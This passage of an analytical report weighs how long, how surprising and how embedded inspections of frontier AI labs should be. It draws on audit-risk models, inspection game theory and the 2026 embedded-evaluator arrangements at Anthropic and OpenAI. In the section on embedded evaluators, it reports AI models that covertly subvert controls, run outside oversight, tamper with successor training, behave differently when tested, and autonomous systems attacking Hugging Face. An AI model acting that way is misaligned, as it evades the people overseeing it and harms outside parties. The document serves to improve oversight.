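Financial auditors can draw on their earlier audits of the same company and on long experience of where accounts go wrong, but inspectors of AI labs have almost nothing comparable. Brundage and colleagues checked whether their categories of risk covered the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Inspectors can learn from such a catalogue what kinds of harm occur, but not how often a lab falsifies a training record, because it leaves out false records that nobody has discovered and doesn't count the labs or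 records where nothing went wrong.

If an inspector can say only that inherent risk and control risk each lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the model gives a very wide range for the number of records to read, from 0 to 160.

One answer is to set both at 1 until there is evidence for something lower. That is safe, but it makes the risk view the same as the sample-size view, with 181 records for every lab. Another is to use the model only for comparisons within a lab, as when an inspector reads every reward change and only a sample of the rest.

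Inspectors can also correct their judgements as they go. The PCAOB requires auditors to revise their risk assessments if they find more errors than they had assumed. This helps, but not reliably, because an inspector who trusts a lab more reads fewer records and is less likely to discover that the trust was misplaced. If the example lab has five false records and a trusting inspector reads only 52 records, there is a 50 percent chance that the sample contains none of the false ones, and the inspector would then have no reason to revise the assessment.

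### Management override and fraud

Internal controls work best against mistakes by people with little power. IAASA warns that people can defeat controls by colluding and managers can override them, so some control risk always remains. At an AI lab, the head of research might tell the reviewer to approve a record, or the chief executive might release a model before the safety team has finished. A sample of past approvals would give inspectors little evidence of either.

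An inspector can respond by giving no credit to controls that senior managers can switch off. The inspector keeps control risk at 1 for those and lowers it only for controls that managers can't easily change, such as an automatic job log that an outside party stores. This lengthens the inspection but puts the time where concealment is easiest.

Fraud also lowers the recognition rate, q. IAASA notes that colluding staff may falsify documents well enough that an auditor accepts them as valid, and that auditors are not trained to authenticate documents and have no legal power of search. Auditors are allowed to treat records as genuine unless they have a reason not to. These rules are reasonable for checking the accounts of a mostly honest company, but they would help an AI lab that is hiding something to keep it hidden.

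The PCAOB's version of the model assumes that the risk of an auditor failing to recognise a misstatement in a document is negligible. If clever falsification reduces q, the chance of recognising a false record on reading it, to 0.1, then reading 181 records leaves a detection risk of 79 percent instead of 5 percent, and reading all 400 only lowers it to 59 percent. Even after reading all 400, the inspector can reach an audit risk of 5 percent only if they already believe there is less than a 9 percent chance that the false records exist and have got past the controls.

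So an inspector who suspects fraud needs evidence from outside the records more than a larger sample of them. IAASA says more generally that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The SEC, the US securities regulator, warns in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that auditors who focus on the risk of error may overlook the risk of fraud.

According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the international board's revised fraud standard aims to reinforce professional scepticism throughout the audit and takes effect on 15 December 2026. *Overview of Key Revisions to ISA 240 and ISA 570*, from the Pakistani accountancy institute ICAP, describes a new requirement that auditors stand back before finishing, reassess the risk of fraud and decide whether their evidence is sufficient. An inspector at an AI lab could do the same by keeping separate estimates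 of detection risk for honest error and deliberate concealment throughout the inspection, since a single figure would hide the difference.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The January 2026 proposal from Brundage and colleagues centers on this distinction between error and deception. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Each level includes the access granted at the previous one and adds more.

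| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment |
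| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
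| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The wording of the conclusions changes too. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that, after three weeks, they had found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The first statement resembles limited assurance, and the second is closer to what people expect from a full audit.

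These durations are expert judgement, not measured detection rates. Brundage and colleagues attach no detection probability to any level, and they describe their cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. When they wrote, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with significant investment, but they were not certain of either.

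If staff accounted for the whole cost, at an illustrative $10,000 per person-week, AAL-1 would take 30 to 60 person-weeks and AAL-2 would take 100 or more. By this rough measure, METR's 27 person-weeks at Anthropic would fall just short of AAL-1, although METR also interviewed staff, which went beyond testing a model.

Reading all 400 training-change records at the example lab takes 20 person-weeks. An AAL-1 auditor couldn't do it even with 30, because the training logs only become available at AAL-2, and then only as samples. An undisclosed training run lies almost entirely outside the auditor's access at both levels, so extra weeks would hardly raise the chance of finding it. Much of the difference between the levels therefore comes from access, and the durations partly depend on how much material the lab lets auditors examine.

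Brundage and colleagues would base the level on risk, using a lower one where a mistaken audit would do less damage and a higher one where the stakes are greater or the company has strong incentives to cut corners. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean companies whose systems came within three months of the state of the art in the past year.

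Basing inspection time on how capable a lab's models are avoids one weakness of the audit-risk model. Under that model, a lab that conceals its failures well looks low-risk and gets a shorter inspection, which makes the failures even less likely to be found. A capability rule is harder to exploit because outsiders can test released models themselves. However, a lab may keep its most capable model unreleased, and the rule doesn't reward an honest lab for having better controls.

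### Published rules on audit time

Some rules already adjust outside scrutiny to risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, unless they have shown that a model is as safe as a comparable one or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the first exception, a judgement about risk can eliminate outside testing, much as in the bottom row of the 400-record table.

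For the number of hours, the closest thing to a rule is an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published by ISO (2025) for the bodies that certify AI management systems. A management system here means a company's policies and processes for handling AI. The standard has a compulsory annex on audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, lists the days by the number of people whose work the system covers:

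| People covered | Days for a company that builds and deploys AI | Days for a company with several AI roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 |

A company in the bottom row has at least twelve times as many people as one in the top row, but its audit takes less than three times as long. Although headcount is a sensible guide to how many processes and documents need review, it is a poor guide to how likely a failure is or how much harm it would do, since a small team can train a dangerous model.

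The standard also restricts how certifiers can shorten audits and whom they can send, according to several clauses reproduced in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board. A certifier may look at a company in advance to settle the audit's scope and the company's readiness, but may not do preparatory work that would justify a shorter audit. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, although the team can divide the more specialised technical knowledge among its members. Between August and October 2026, European standards bodies consulted on adopting the same text, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026).

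These audits check whether a company has suitable processes and follows them, which is a smaller task than finding a concealed failure. Thirteen auditor days are 104 working hours, in which the auditors could check 52 training-change records at two hours each if they did nothing else. Checking 52 records is enough only if the inspector already thinks there is just a 10 percent chance that the false records exist and have got past the lab's controls.

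## The view that surprise matters more than length

The sample-size and risk views both start with a failure that is already in the lab when the inspector arrives. Game theorists start earlier, with a lab that wants to hide something and uses what it knows of the inspection plan to choose when and where. If inspectors come every June, the lab can skip a safety test in July and have most of a year before anyone looks. Extending the June visit from two weeks to six would barely shorten that wait. On this view, inspectors should prioritize making their visits unpredictable over making them longer.

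### From arms control to inspection games

The idea comes from the arms control debates of the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies, according to Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004). *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, which Dresher wrote at RAND, an American research institute, examines how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. The events might be weapons coming off an assembly line, or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests.

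*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes Dresher's game, in which the violator can count the inspector's visits and is caught only if the inspector visits in the same period as the violation. Announced inspections are useless under these rules because the violator can pick another period. Suppose the game lasts twelve one-month periods, the violator intends one violation, and the violator would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding. With one inspection, von Stengel's formulas put the violator's expected gain at 85 percent of the gain from an unopposed violation. With six inspections at well-chosen random times, it falls to 18 percent.

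In 1982 Diamond published a version in which evidence of a violation lasts, so a later inspection still finds it. The violator tries to delay detection for as long as possible, and the inspector tries to minimize that delay. *Inspection games*, a 2002 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance as well as weapons. It treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

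### One inspection at a secret time

Diamond assumed that an inspection always finds an earlier violation. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) drops that assumption. Its example is a plant that saves money by letting sewage into a river, where the damage grows every week. An AI lab that quietly stopped monitoring how its staff use an unreleased model would be in a similar position.

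The inspector has one inspection to use during the year, and it misses an existing violation with probability β. A complete check at the end of the year finds any violation. The violator doesn't notice the inspection unless it raises an alarm. The violator wants the longest possible delay between the violation and its discovery, and the inspector wants the shortest.

Suppose first that β is zero and everyone knows the inspection will come in the middle of the year. A violator who starts on the first day has 26 weeks before discovery. One who starts just after the inspection also has 26 weeks, until the year-end check. Any other known date is worse for the inspector, because it makes one of the two gaps longer.

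Giving every day of the year an equal chance of inspection does not help, because a violator who starts on the first day still has 26 weeks on average before the inspection. The inspector has to favour some dates, which a short calculation can identify.

Measure time in years, and let h(t) be the density of the inspection date, so that the chance of an inspection in a short interval dt is h(t)dt. A violator who could start at time t considers waiting for dt longer. The wait costs dt of undiscovered time. It pays off only if the inspection falls in that interval and would have caught the violation, in which case the violator gains the rest of the year, 1 − t. If there are no false alarms, the cost and the expected gain are equal when

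(1 − β)(1 − t)h(t) = 1

The inspector chooses h(t) to satisfy this equation, so that the violator gains nothing by picking one starting time over another. The density therefore rises as the year goes on. The chances add up to 1 at a time b, after which the inspector never comes:

b = 1 − e^(−(1−β))

A violator who starts at b runs undiscovered until the year-end check, for a time of 1 − b. Every earlier start gives the same delay on average, so

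expected delay = e^(−(1−β)) years

If the inspection never misses a violation (β = 0), the expected delay is 1/e of a year, or about 19 weeks, and the inspector always comes before the end of week 33. Choosing the date well and keeping it secret cuts the delay from 26 weeks to 19 without lengthening the inspection. If the inspection misses half of all violations, the expected delay is e^(−0.5) of a year, or about 32 weeks.

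Rothenstein and Zamir's full formula includes the false alarm probability α:

expected delay = α/(1 − β + α) + (1 − β)/(1 − β + α) × (1 − α)^((1 − β + α)/α)

As α approaches zero, the first term vanishes and the rest approaches e^(−(1−β)), which is the result above. A false alarm helps the violator slightly here, because the violator then knows that the year's only inspection is over. With β at zero, a 10 percent false alarm probability raises the expected delay from 19.1 weeks to 19.6.

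### More visits or more thorough ones

A violator who can see the inspector arrive has an extra option, which is to wait for the visit and start as soon as it ends. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, worked out what this does to inspections of nuclear plants. For one, two or three visits a year, their results all fit one formula, where k is the number of visits:

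expected delay = 1/(1 + k(1 − β)) years

With one visit at time t, a violator who starts on the first day can expect a delay of (1 − β)t + β, and one who waits until after the visit can expect 1 − t. The inspector does best by choosing the t that makes these delays equal. Randomizing t doesn't help, because both delays are linear in t, so only the average date matters. An inspector whose visits are visible can therefore announce the dates without increasing the expected delay.

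The table compares this with the study's results for visits that the violator can't see.

| Visits a year | Miss probability per visit | Expected delay if the violator sees the visits | Expected delay if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 26.0 weeks | 19.1 weeks |
| 1 | 0.5 | 34.7 weeks | 31.5 weeks |
| 2 | 0 | 17.3 weeks | 11.1 weeks |
| 2 | 0.5 | 26.0 weeks | 22.5 weeks |

These figures don't support the strong claim that surprise matters more than length. For a single visit that misses half of all violations, secrecy shortens the delay by about 3 weeks. Making the visit thorough enough to miss nothing shortens it by almost 9 weeks, and so does adding a second visit of the same quality.

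The benefit of secrecy can also be measured in person-weeks. Suppose one of 400 records is false, and an inspector reads 20 a week and always recognises the false one on reading it. A secret visit of 10 person-weeks covers half the records. To achieve the same expected delay, a visit on a known date would have to cover 65 percent of them, which takes 13 person-weeks. Secrecy therefore saves about 3 person-weeks. It is worth much more to an inspector who already finds everything, because no single visit on a known date, however long, can bring the expected delay below 26 weeks.

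Under the formula for visible visits, an inspector can trade the number of visits against their thoroughness. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a store of 100 sealed casks of used nuclear fuel, one with a broken seal. An inspector who checks n seals has an n in 100 chance of finding it. To cut the expected delay to about 29 weeks, the inspector can check 78 seals in one visit, with a β of 0.22, or 39 in each of two visits, with a β of 0.61. The total is 78 either way because the formula depends only on k(1 − β). The single visit should come in about week 23, and the two visits in about weeks 11 and 23.

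Both plans need six and a half hours of checking, at five minutes a seal. The choice depends on the cost of each extra trip and on how many seals an inspector can check in a day. Avenhaus and Krieger estimate that administrative work may leave only two or three hours for the seals in a one-day visit, so the single visit would take about three days.

If the violator can't see the visits, dividing the work does lengthen the expected delay. It is 22.5 weeks with two secret visits at a β of 0.5, compared with 19.1 weeks with one secret visit that misses nothing.

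Avenhaus and Krieger recommend that authorities who can't agree on assumptions plan for a violator who sees the visits, because that assumption gives the longest delays. They acknowledge that it may seem surprising that a study of unannounced inspections ends by allowing inspectors to announce them.

### As soon as possible, or before a deadline

In the games described so far, the inspector wants to find the violation as soon as possible, and each week of delay counts the same. In what game theorists call a critical-time game, the inspector instead wins by finding the violation within a fixed period and loses otherwise. In nuclear safeguards, that period would be the time a state needs to turn the material into a weapon.

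Surprise is much more valuable when there is a deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger compare finding a violation as soon as possible with finding it within one quarter, for a store that inspectors can visit once a year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The visit detects any violation already under way. To find a violation as soon as possible, the inspector should choose those dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The expected delay is then about 24 weeks, only slightly better than the 26 weeks for a known mid-year date. To find it within one quarter, the inspector should give each date the same chance, and will succeed one time in three. With a known date the inspector would never succeed, because the violator could always start more than a quarter before discovery.

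The study mostly plans for discovery as soon as possible, partly because governments may take weeks or months to act on it anyway. That reason is weaker for an AI lab, where a regulator or the lab's own board might be able to stop a release in a day. The natural deadline for discovering a skipped evaluation is release day.

Suppose the example lab plans to skip the tests for one of its 12 releases this year, and inspectors can secretly check the run-up to one release chosen at random. They have at most a 1 in 12 chance of catching the omission in time. To reach 90 percent, they would have to cover 11 of the 12 releases. If they announced a plan that left out even one release, they would have no chance, because the lab would skip the tests for that one. Inspectors who can't cover every release therefore need surprise, but they still need to cover most releases to have a high chance of catching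 the omission.

### Deterrence

An inspection can also succeed by persuading a lab not to break the rules. Avenhaus (2004) gives the condition in its simplest form. Let d be the violator's gain from an undetected violation and p the loss from a detected one. Breaking the rules doesn't pay if the expected loss, p(1 − β), exceeds the expected gain, dβ. That happens when

β < p/(p + d)

If the gain from a violation equals the penalty for being caught, the inspector must catch more than half of all violations to deter them. That threshold falls to a fifth if the penalty is four times the gain, and rises to four-fifths if the gain is four times the penalty. When penalties are heavy, an inspection can therefore be quite short and still deter violations.

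To deter a violation whose gain grows with time, the penalty has to outweigh the gain over the expected delay before detection. Under Avenhaus and Krieger's conditions, with one perfect inspection a year, the penalty must be worth at least 26 weeks of gain if the date is known, but only a little over 19 if the date is random and secret. If the inspection has a 50% chance of missing the violation (β = 0.5), the figures are about 35 and 32 weeks, so surprise again adds less when inspectors often miss violations.

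False alarms also hurt honest operators, which makes honesty less attractive. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a follow-up paper with the same main title, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) found that false alarms raise the penalty needed for deterrence. They concluded that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning visits, because false alarms barely change the best inspection dates.

An inspector can deter violations even if the method for choosing inspection dates is public. In von Stengel's extension of Dresher's game, the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule without revealing the dates, and the violator then obeys the rules while any inspections remain. An inspector of an AI lab could do the same and avoid using the last visit early in the year.

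*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models AI companies that can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to work. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when they face a good auditor. Unsafe companies develop faster and usually reach the market first. An auditor who catches one slows it down, but it may still overtake its safer rival, so the delay can be too weak a penalty to deter unsafe work.

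Bova also warns against paying auditors mainly for the violations they catch. If companies behave well whenever the auditor is good, a good auditor will catch and earn very little. The paper recommends paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. For the same reason, a low number of findings may mean either that the inspectors are poor or that they are good enough to deter violations.

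These conditions are hard to apply mainly because nobody has measured d or p for an AI lab. A lab that expects to gain a lot from releasing a model a month before its competitors might accept a high chance of discovery.

### Lasting evidence and inspectors who need permission

The case for surprise is weaker at an AI lab if the evidence lasts. If the lab skips a test in July, the test log will still show the gap the following June. As long as the log is complete and nobody can alter it, a careful inspector will find the same gaps on an announced visit as on a surprise one. The date of the visit affects only how soon the inspector finds them.

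Other evidence may disappear or change within hours. Staff can switch a safety filter back on, delete chat messages, or give the inspector a safer version of the model than the one they use. For this kind of evidence, Dresher's game is a better guide than Diamond's, and warning the lab could reduce the chance of detection to almost zero.

It is also generous to assume that the year-end check will find the failure, because no inspection of an AI lab is certain to find everything. Suppose the only inspection is an annual visit on a known date, and each visit has an independent 50 percent chance of finding the failure. A lab that breaks a rule just after one visit will then go undiscovered for an average of two years. More thorough visits would shorten that time a lot.

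Surprise schedules can also delay the discovery of accidents, which aren't timed to avoid inspections. If accidents are equally likely throughout the year, a single perfect inspection at mid-year, followed by the year-end check, finds them after 13 weeks on average. The random schedule that works best against a deliberate violator takes about 15.6 weeks. An inspector who thinks most failures at a lab are accidents should therefore prefer the fixed mid-year date.

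The most serious practical objection is that inspectors can seldom arrive at an AI lab unannounced. They need accounts, computing power and employees to explain the records, and at present most of this depends on the lab's cooperation. METR, for example, could hardly have interviewed Anthropic's staff without the company's knowledge. For an inspection like that, the table's column for visible visits applies, and choosing the date at random has no benefit.

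Even inspectors who need no permission can lose the element of surprise. Avenhaus (2004) discusses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. He suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work.

A short-notice inspection can be nearly as good as an unannounced one if surveillance covers the time between the warning and the inspector's arrival. According to the 2010 study, the IAEA uses short-notice inspections in place of unannounced ones where it has such surveillance, and the inspector then checks the recordings for undeclared activity. If an AI lab had a day's notice, a log that staff can't edit could serve the same purpose, provided it covered the filters, model versions and messages that someone might want to change.

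An inspector can also announce the date but keep the random sample of records secret. This protects against a lab that alters selected records before the visit, but not against one that has time to falsify all of them or can delay access to the records the inspector picks.

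## The view that inspectors must work inside the lab with staff-level access

Supporters of this view want developers to bring in a few outsiders, known as embedded evaluators, and give them desks, company laptops and much the same access as staff. The evaluators would stay while engineers train, test and use new models, so they would not need to arrive unannounced. One reason for this arrangement is that some failures happen long before a model is finished. Another is that a visitor may not know which records to ask for.

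### Failures that come before the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model could start running without the company's oversight or tamper with its successor's training while only the lab's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and nobody can check those by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

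Apollo's main example is an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose so early in development that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release and that testing just before release does not adequately manage the risk.

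Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about a model that might covertly subvert its controls: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with only the finished model can check the claim about strong tests, but checking the other three requires training records, logs of internal use and access to the monitors.

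Anthropic justifies embedding evaluators by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would rather show that information to a few evaluators and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

Working inside the lab also helps an inspector learn where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A conversation with the right engineer can raise the detection probability by making the inspector more likely to open the right file and to recognise the fault in it.

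These benefits come partly from staying longer and partly from doing more work, and a calculation can separate the two. Suppose the evidence of a failure lasts two weeks, as when staff switch off a monitor and later restore it. The evidence is equally likely to appear at any time of year, and the inspectors have full access and search at random. They find it at a rate λ of 0.1 per person-week if it is hard to spot and 1 per person-week if it is easy to spot.

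| Inspection | Person-weeks a year | Chance of finding hard-to-spot evidence | Chance of finding easy-to-spot evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 inspectors for 11 weeks | 27.5 | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| The same effort spread over the year | 27.5 | 10 percent | 65 percent |
| 6 inspectors all year | 312 | 70 percent | almost 100 percent |

Spreading the same effort over the year nearly triples the chance of finding the easy evidence, but barely changes the chance of finding the hard evidence, which takes more inspectors to find. If the evidence is permanent, like a gap in an otherwise complete test log, continuous presence mainly affects how soon somebody finds it.

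### The arrangements made in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic announced its first such team, from METR, on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

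The table shows person-weeks for the arrangements with known durations. The totals count everyone on a team as working full time with no leave, so the true figures are probably lower. The exception is METR's assessment from August to October, where the staff figure already allows for part-time work.

| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | about 2.5 full-time posts | 11 weeks | about 27 |
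| METR's continuing team at Anthropic | 6 | ongoing | 312 a year |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | about 104 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | no published number | 6 weeks | 6 for each person |

At the illustrative $10,000 per person-week used earlier, a year of METR's continuing team would cost about $3.1 million. That is roughly the scale of an AAL-3 audit, the level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect most concealment. Apollo's pilot is about the size of the smallest AAL-2 audit. But these levels also assume certain kinds of access, and the 2026 agreements vary widely in how much of that access they grant.

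The six METR employees at Anthropic have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

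At OpenAI, each assessor has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work, under "scoped rules of access", on whether models try to subvert their controls during training, testing and internal use. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives Apollo's publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

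Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

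Transluce will give its complete findings to an independent safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, including any safety failures its staff find in them.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. This includes looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and a team that helps engineers debug a training run is indeed closer to a supplier than an inspector.

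### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best documented embedded assessment is METR's study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

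METR's team interviewed staff and had a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists figures on each stage of training and the computing power used for it, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Lorica adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which labs sell use of their models), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

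METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

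When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably influenced the one in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the result, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

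Internal data raised the estimate somewhat. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and about 1.9 once METR could add recent internal models. With data from public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

### The August risk report

METR also reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the report understated how much research had sped up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures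 that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In this case, an inspector found a gap between what a lab told the public and what it knew. But the gap was small, and Anthropic had handed over the document that revealed it. The right to read the private report probably mattered more than the eleven weeks, since comparing two versions of one section takes days at most. The weeks were more useful for judging whether the private estimate was sound.

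Some weaknesses are visible with less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey, among other things. This fault is in the argument, so a careful reader can find it without working inside the company.

Shorter visits can also find technical faults. In three-week exercises during 2026, one METR employee at Anthropic and a two-person team at OpenAI each found several previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents.

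### What METR could not see or publish

Anthropic limited METR's access and could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the speed-up will continue.

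METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

Redaction happens after the inspector has found a failure, so it lowers the chance that the public learns about the failure without changing the chance of detection. If an inspector has a 60 percent chance of finding a failure and then a 50 percent chance of being free to describe it, the public has only a 30 percent chance of learning about it from the report. Extra weeks of inspection do little to raise the chance that the inspector can describe what they found. A lab's board or a regulator could still act on the full report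 if it received one, as the OpenAI Foundation's committee will from Transluce.

Redacted conclusions can still have an effect. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the project, read only the public version of the report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

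### Six people in a company of thousands

A month before the METR team's arrival was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. One objection is that METR has too few staff. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. In Gyges's view, METR could not even record what the company does, let alone check it.

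Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Another is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant site. According to press reports from 2012, about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and about 70 staff from another federal regulator worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. The figures for plant employees below are typical, and the figure for Anthropic is an assumption consistent with "thousands".

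| Organisation | Resident inspectors | Employees | Employees per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant | 2 | 500–800 | 250–400 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 6 | 3,000–6,000 | 500–1,000 |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | about 110 | about 260,000 | about 2,400 |

By this measure, METR's coverage is lower than that of the inspectors at a nuclear plant but higher than that of the examiners at the bank. This weakens the staffing objection but doesn't eliminate it, because the comparison leaves out outside support and the pace of change. The NRC's resident inspectors can call in specialists from a large agency. A nuclear plant also changes slowly, while a lab may change its models every week.

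Workload is a better guide to how many evaluators a lab needs than the number of employees. At the example lab, six evaluators have 312 person-weeks a year. Checking all 96 safety tests and all 400 training changes would take about 30 person-weeks. If the evaluators spent the remaining 282 on the main training run, at half a day per segment, they would cover 28 percent of its 10,000 segments, so six people are far too few to read the whole run.

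Finding people who can recognise a fault in a frontier training run is probably harder than finding the money for a larger team. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 7,100 person-weeks at $10,000 each, although METR has many other uses for the money.

### Permission and independence

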